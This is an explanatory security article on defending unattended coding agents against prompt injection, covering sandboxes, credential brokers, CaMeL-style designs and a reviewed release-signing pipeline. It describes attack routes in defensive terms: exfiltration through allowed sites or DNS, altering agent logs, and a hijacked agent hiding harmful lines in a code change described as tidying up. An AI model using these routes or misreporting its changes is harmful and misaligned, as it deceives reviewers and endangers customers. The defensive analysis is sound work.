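No public report up to December 2026 appears to describe a hijacked agent validly signing hostile software. The Cline release is not an example, because Cline began attaching signed provenance records only with version 2.4.0. OpenAI's certificate incidents are also not examples, because they did not involve a hijacked agent.

If an attacker tricked an agent into signing malware, the company would probably learn of it when somebody outside found the malware with the company's valid signature. The company would probably suspect a stolen key first, since that explanation is familiar and requires no agent. To establish that an agent was responsible, investigators would need both a record of the agent running the signing tool on the malicious file and the text that led it to do so.

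The company might also discover the problem itself by comparing its signing log with its list of releases. Cline made a similar check after the attack by matching its published versions to its source code and build records. A check like Cline's would reveal an unexpected release on a public registry, but it would miss a signed file that the attacker sent directly to victims unless the company also had a complete list of signatures. Neither comparison would show that an agent had added harmful code to a genuine release.

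Ordinary security monitoring may not help much. Elastic says that coding agents are signed by known vendors and routinely open shells, edit files and install helper programs, so alerts about them are hard to investigate. On a machine that prepares releases, running the signing tool would look even less suspicious, because that is part of the agent's job.

The agent's own files might contain better evidence. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) maps the records that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity's command-line tool leave on a user's machine. Programs running as that user can often read these records, so a hijacked agent might also be able to alter or delete them. An investigator would want a copy stored where the agent could not reach it.

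The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. It may mean that few publishers let unattended agents sign software, or that attackers can usually get what they want with a publishing token. But a company could also have suffered such an attack and reported it as a stolen key. In the Cline case, Bargury could recover the deleted issue only because GH Archive copies public activity on GitHub. If the injected instruction had been in a private support ticket or on a web page that the attacker later changed, there might have been no copy.

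## Which safeguards limit the damage, and what does each leave open?

No defence stops every injection, so developers also have to decide what a hijacked agent should be unable to do. NVIDIA advises agent designers to "assume prompt injection", that is, to design as if an attacker can control the model's output and everything that follows from it. Training, input filters and approval classifiers make a successful attack less likely, while sandboxes, separate machines, credential brokers and narrow tokens limit the harm if one succeeds.

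| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sandbox | Reading keys or changing files outside the project | Exceptions for tools that need other folders | Harmful code inside the project |
| Network allowlist | Sending data to an unknown server | A new rule for each site the work requires | Sending data through an allowed site |
| Separate user account | Reading the developer's own files and sessions | A second set of tools and settings | Network access, and any credentials the account holds |
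| Virtual machine | The same, plus most ways of breaking out | Memory, setup time and upkeep | Shared folders, and accounts signed in inside it |
| Credential broker | Copying a credential | Rules for every service the agent uses | Harmful requests that the rules allow |
| Short-lived token for one task | Use after the task or outside it | Working out what each task needs | Harm within the task |

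### Sandboxes and network limits

A file sandbox works regardless of the model's output. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file against a list of permitted folders, so a command that tries to read an SSH key outside those folders fails, even if the agent hides the command in a script.

A list of permitted commands is a weaker substitute, because ordinary commands can do unexpected things. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the example of "find", a standard command that searches for files but can also run code on each file it finds. They suggest giving the agent a purpose-built search tool instead.

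The agent still has to write to the project, and the code it writes can do harm later, outside the sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hijacked agent that adds a reference to a malicious package and relies on the developer to install it when the program fails to build. The agent could also add code that contacts the attacker's server when somebody runs the program. A developer who tries out the agent's work on an ordinary laptop therefore loses much of the sandbox's protection, so the first test should take place inside the sandbox too.

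A network allowlist is a list of sites the agent may contact. The agent's traffic goes through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to listed sites and refuses the rest. An allowlist would have blocked the connection to the attacker's server in the 0DIN demonstration.

But an attacker can still get data out through an allowed site. Most coding agents need access to GitHub, where an attacker can also have an account. The s1ngularity attackers uploaded stolen data to public GitHub repositories, which a rule allowing all of GitHub would have permitted. A stricter proxy could allow only the company's own repositories, but it would have to decrypt each request to see which repository it was for. Even then, a hijacked agent could paste a secret into a comment on one of the company's public issues.

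DNS needs a separate limit because an agent can put a secret in a domain name it looks up, and the lookup may reach the attacker's name server even if the proxy then refuses the connection.

Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. This matters most overnight, when a blocked download can waste eight hours. Allowing more sites in advance can prevent this, but each added site gives an attacker another possible route out of the sandbox.

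Sandboxes are also often optional. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorized Cline release installed, runs its tools in containers only if the user turns this on. OpenClaw's documentation warns that the containers are "not a perfect security boundary".

### A separate account or a virtual machine

The simplest way to keep an agent away from a developer's files is to run it under a second user account on the same computer. The operating system prevents ordinary accounts from reading each other's private folders, so the agent can't open the developer's SSH keys or browser sessions. However, the second account has normal network access unless someone restricts it, and if it has administrator rights, the agent can still read everything.

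A virtual machine runs the agent in its own operating system, as if on a separate computer. NVIDIA considers development containers less effective for unattended agents. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host computer, so a kernel flaw could let the agent escape.

A virtual machine also suits unattended work because the developer can delete it after each task and start from a clean copy. This removes any instruction file, altered setting or hidden program that an attacker left on the machine, but it doesn't undo changes the agent made elsewhere, such as adding an access key on GitHub.

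The weak point is usually something the developer added for convenience. A shared folder may expose files that the virtual machine was supposed to keep out of reach. SSH forwarding lets programs in the virtual machine log in to other servers using the developer's key on the laptop. The key never leaves the laptop, but a hijacked agent can use it while the connection is open.

### Credential brokers

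A credential broker is a program that adds credentials to an agent's requests, so that the agent never has them. For a request to GitHub, it works like this:

1. The agent sends the request without a token, or with a dummy one.
2. The sandbox forwards the request to the broker, which runs outside the sandbox.
3. The broker checks the destination and the action against rules that the agent can't edit.
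4. If the rules allow the request, the broker adds the real token and sends it to GitHub.
5. The broker returns GitHub's answer to the agent.

If credentials are kept outside the agent's environment, a hijacked agent can't find and copy them. When the developer stops the agent, the attacker's access ends too, unless the attacker has already used it to create another way in. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code handles code uploads this way. For a developer's own machine, Sophos points to a tool called nono, which keeps credentials out of the agent's memory and blocks sensitive folders. It suits local work but not long-running remote agents.

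A broker still performs requests that the agent should not have made. Suppose the rules let the agent propose changes to a public library. If an injected instruction gets it to put private code in a proposal, the broker adds the token and GitHub publishes the code. The broker can check that the request is for the right repository, but it can't reliably check whether the developer would want the text published.

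How much a broker prevents therefore depends on how detailed its rules are, and some services make detailed rules difficult. GitHub's GraphQL API receives every request at a single web address, so a rule based on addresses can't distinguish reading an issue from deleting a branch. The broker has to examine the contents of the request. It should also refuse any request that creates a credential, because GitHub's response would contain a secret that the agent could copy.

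A broker also collects many credentials in one place, which makes it a valuable target. If it runs under the same user account as the agent, with no sandbox between them, the agent may be able to read the credentials from the broker's files.

### Tokens for one task

In spring 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also recommend granting extra rights only for the part of a task that needs them and revoking those rights immediately afterwards.

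Maya's agent would get the narrow token from the earlier example, set to expire when the task ends. An attacker could still misuse the token during the task, and an overnight job may need one that lasts eight hours or that the agent's tools can renew. A short lifetime gives little protection if the agent itself can request new tokens, so the program that starts the job should request the token and fix its permissions before the agent reads anything.

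The main drawback of limiting an agent's access to what its task needs is that somebody has to predict those needs. If the cause of a bug turns out to be in a second repository, the agent has to stop until a person grants access to it. A company could avoid these delays by giving every agent access to every repository, but would lose most of the benefit of the limits.

A broker and a narrow token can also each limit the damage if the other fails. If an attacker copies the token from the broker, the token's limits still apply. If the token is too broad, the broker's rules may still block the request.

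### The Rule of Two for a coding agent

Another safeguard restricts what the agent reads or what it can do afterward. Meta's Rule of Two, described earlier, allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Meta says an agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously and needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

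Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical coding agent that works on a company's internal systems. This agent has to access and change production systems, so it may not process untrustworthy input. A filter checks who wrote the data before the agent can read it, and a person reviews material that the filter may have excluded by mistake.

Filtering what an agent reads by its source is hard to do well in software development. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a library wrote the AGENTS.md file during the build, so a filter based on who submitted each file to the repository would have no author for it. To block that file, the filter would have to exclude everything of unknown origin, which might include much of the output the agent needs to fix a bug.

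Maya's overnight agent is an easier case. It reads a stranger's report and submits a proposed change, so under the rule it must not have access to anything sensitive. A virtual machine containing only the public library would meet that requirement. The agent could not also prepare signed releases, because that would give it the third property, sensitive access.

Meta also allows an agent to switch between permitted combinations during a session. For example, it could search the internet and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any injected text would stay in the model's context after the switch, so the restriction would have to last for the rest of the session. Starting a new session removes the text from the context, but not from a file the agent saved earlier.

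Meta acknowledges that some useful agents don't fit the rule, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Unattended coding agents are often in this group. Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually provide the approval, but the tests of Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review show that their error rates are still a problem.

### Six design patterns

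Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply the principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it limits outside text | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Very little, but the agent can't react to what it finds |
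| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the model with tools handles the results without seeing them | Distort the information that the first model extracts |
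| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Change the data that the program processes |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

All six make an agent less flexible, which the paper presents as an acceptable trade-off for security. It describes reliable guarantees as unlikely for a general-purpose agent built on current language models.

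"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" includes a case study of a software engineering agent that reads documentation, installs packages and submits code. In the paper's safest design, a model without tools reads the documentation for an unfamiliar package and converts it into a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The coding agent reads only this list. An injected instruction is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

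The paper doesn't measure this loss. The design also covers only part of the job, because a bug report describes in ordinary language what went wrong, and nobody can reduce it to a list of functions.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a 2025 defence, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, but someone has hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider.

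1. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but nothing from the database. It writes a short Python program that fetches the records, summarizes them and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs this code line by line. It stores the records in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, summarizes the records. It may obey the hidden instruction, but it can only produce text.
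4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value that record where it came from and, where relevant, who may read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that these tags follow a value through later steps, so an address taken from an untrusted email still counts as untrusted when the program uses it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

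The hidden instruction can't make the agent send an email, because the program contains no step that sends one. This protection holds even if the instruction completely controls the quarantined model's output, so it doesn't depend on any model detecting an attack.

An attacker may still be able to change the data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks that supply false information rather than instructions, for example by imitating the punctuation that separates one record from the next. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, 25.0% against CaMeL without security policies and 23.1% against CaMeL with its normal policies. For a coding agent, the false information could be the name of a package to install, and the program would then follow its plan but install the attacker's package.

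CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the Slack task among three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The lead agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, read the hidden instruction and emailed the data to the outsider.

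One remedy passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On a benchmark its developers built for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. CaMeL ran without security policies in these tests, so the results measure only its separation of the plan from the data.

When one agent delegates a task to another in Claude Code's auto mode, the second agent's classifier receives the task as if the user had written it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions when it finishes. If the final check finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results.

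### What CaMeL costs, and whether it suits coding

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This is a fairly small loss for such strong protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their multi-agent version also made agents less useful, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simpler defences that change the prompt or filter the input.

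AgentDojo's tasks involve email, banking, travel, chat and file storage, so the 77% is weak evidence about programming. No published test seems to measure CaMeL on coding tasks, where there is good reason to expect a larger loss. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) points out that a software agent has to inspect the project, run commands, observe failures and revise its ideas. It can't write the whole program in advance, because the right next step depends on an error message it hasn't seen yet.

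*Takedown* (2025) notes that separating instructions from data doesn't help when the attacker controls a rule file or a tool's description, because the agent is supposed to treat these as instructions. Someone would have to verify every such file or description before CaMeL's privileged model could safely read it.

Hu and colleagues propose a looser separation and test it on programming tasks. An Explore Agent reads the bug report but can't run commands. A Safe Agent can run commands and change the code but never reads the report. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a short hint about what to do next. The program cuts off or blocks any hint that exceeds a length limit, and a filter checks the rest for injected instructions.

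The researchers took bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from public projects, and added instructions telling the agent to write or delete a file. They report that their design prevented the attacks while the agent still fixed bugs well, and that it did better than stricter forms of separation. This result is more relevant to coding agents than any for CaMeL, but the researchers were testing their own design.

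Its security also depends on short hints being safe, which may not remain true. Hu and colleagues expect them to be safe because they observed that attacks on the strongest models now tend to need long injected texts. But in the 0DIN demonstration, the agent only had to run one ordinary-looking setup command, which would easily fit in a hint. The Safe Agent also reads the output of the commands it runs, so an error message could mislead it even without a hint.

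Other systems try to control what outside text can influence without fixing the whole plan in advance. According to *CARI* (2026), FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity attach security labels to an agent's data, while Progent lets a developer write rules for each tool. These systems may suit coding better than a complete plan, but someone still has to write rules that allow useful work and block harmful actions.

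### One release from start to finish

A company can protect its signing key without solving any of these problems if it keeps the agent out of the steps that produce a signed release. Suppose Maya's company wants its agent to fix a bug overnight and release the fix the next day.

1. **The agent proposes a change.** At 11 p.m. it starts work in a virtual machine that has no signing tool and no publishing token. It changes the code, builds an unsigned file to test the fix, and submits the change for review. Nobody will ever release that file.
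2. **A person reviews the source.** At 8 a.m. Maya reads every changed line, including changes to build scripts and to the list of packages. When she accepts the change, the repository gives that exact version an identifier, which would be different if anybody altered the code.
3. **A separate system rebuilds it.** A build machine that the agent can't reach fetches the version Maya accepted. It starts with an empty cache and uses fixed versions of all packages. The finished file has a hash that begins with 7c41. A second machine repeats the build and gets the same hash.
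4. **A person approves the hash.** Maya's colleague Tom receives a request on his phone with the version's identifier, a list of changes since the last release and the hashes from both machines. They match, so he approves the file whose hash begins with 7c41.
5. **The signing service signs that file only.** It calculates the hash of the file it receives, compares all of it with the hash Tom approved and signs the file if they are identical. The approval then expires, so nobody can reuse it.
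6. **The company publishes the signed file.** Adding the signature changes the file and therefore its hash, so the service records the hashes from before and after signing. The publishing job accepts only files in that record.

The second build in step 3 is useful only if both machines produce exactly the same file. Many build tools insert the time or a folder name into the file, so the company has to remove such differences first. With only one build machine, Tom could still confirm that he was approving that machine's output, but he could not detect an intruder on it.

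| What the hijacked agent tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Copying the signing key | The agent can't reach the signing service |
| Getting its own malicious program signed | Nobody approved that program's hash |
| Adding malware to the file it built overnight | The company never releases that file |
| Poisoning the build cache | The release build starts with an empty cache |
| Replacing the file after Tom approves it | The hash no longer matches |
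| Changing a build script or adding a malicious package | Only Maya's review |
| Hiding a flaw in the program's own code | Only Maya's review |

The last two rows show the main weakness of the process. Suppose an injected instruction gets the agent to fix the bug properly but also to weaken the check on where the program gets its updates. Only two lines of the 400-line change are harmful, and the agent describes them as tidying up. Maya misses them and accepts the change.

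Every later step then works as intended. Both machines build the source that Maya accepted and produce the same hash. Tom has no reason to object, because the file comes from reviewed source. The signing service signs it, and customers' computers accept it. These checks establish that the file matches the approved code, but they don't test whether the code is safe.

The company can make this less likely by focusing on the most dangerous changes. It could require a second reviewer for changes to build scripts, packages, update checks and login code, and limit the size of the changes an agent may submit. It could also refuse new package versions until they have been public for several days. Tom's approval doesn't count as a second review unless he reads the code.

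This process takes some time for each release and more to set up. The company would also no longer have signed builds ready by morning. If testers need signed files sooner, the agent could sign them with a test certificate that only the company's own machines trust. An attacker could misuse that certificate against the testers, but not against customers.

### Official guidance and the agent makers' advice

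The joint guidance of the Five Eyes agencies, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, is more cautious than most of the technical papers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude signing software for customers.

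Several of their more specific recommendations apply directly to unattended coding agents:

- The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need human approval, and the agent should have no say in this.
- A person should approve actions in advance if they have a high impact or are hard to reverse.
- An agent should have no write access to its logs and should not be able to change its own permissions.
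- Riskier agents should run in separate environments, so that a failure in one can't spread.

The agencies advise organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of this advice for individuals, in a notice about an agent that had behaved unexpectedly.

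The guidance lists sound precautions but doesn't rank them or report how well they work. Some would also be difficult to follow literally. For example, the agencies say outgoing network traffic may need human approval, but an agent that had to wait for approval before every download could do little overnight. They refer readers to the SLSA framework for protecting software builds but don't describe a procedure for signing releases.

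Anthropic and OpenAI allow more than the agencies do. Both companies advise against running an agent with neither isolation nor approval checks, but neither tells customers to limit agents to low-risk tasks, and both sell products that work without supervision. They still agree with the agencies on the main point, that an unsupervised agent should run in an isolated environment.

### Should an unattended agent run near valuable credentials?

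Some security advice amounts to a rule that an unattended agent should never run where it can access valuable credentials. The best argument for this rule is that the possible damage depends heavily on what the agent can access. A successful attack may take the company an afternoon to fix if the agent can only propose changes to a public library, but if the agent can use the signing key, the company may have to replace its certificate and many of its past releases.

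The strict rule is also easier to follow correctly, because a credential that isn't on the machine can't leak through a configuration mistake there. But a sandbox may have a forgotten exception, or a broker may have a rule that is too broad, and nobody may notice until an attack.

One argument for relying on containment is that an agent can't do much without credentials. It has to fetch code and submit its work, and many useful tasks involve private repositories. Supervision may not be much safer, since the testers in Anthropic's August study approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A contained agent working overnight may well be less dangerous than an uncontained one whose owner approves every prompt without checking it.

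These positions overlap, because good containment mostly means keeping valuable credentials out of the agent's reach. They differ over the credentials that a task needs. A reasonable test for granting these is whether the company could undo the worst thing an attacker could do with them. The company can reject a bad proposal or delete an unwanted branch, but it can't recall private code that somebody has copied or a signed program that customers have run.

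The strict rule of keeping an agent away from credentials entirely is right for signing keys, publishing tokens and administrator accounts. It causes little disruption, since releases are infrequent and a separate system can handle them. For a token that can only read one repository and propose changes to it, containment is enough if the code is public. The decision is harder for private code, because the agent has to read it to be useful and could leak it through any website it is allowed to reach. A company might accept that risk for an ordinary internal tool, but not for code that contains customers' data or working passwords.

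A developer working alone on one laptop has the hardest choice, because it often holds the code, the logins and the means to publish. Running the agent in a virtual machine with a token for only one repository would remove most of the danger. Without that setup, the developer would do better to stop the agent before leaving the laptop for the night.
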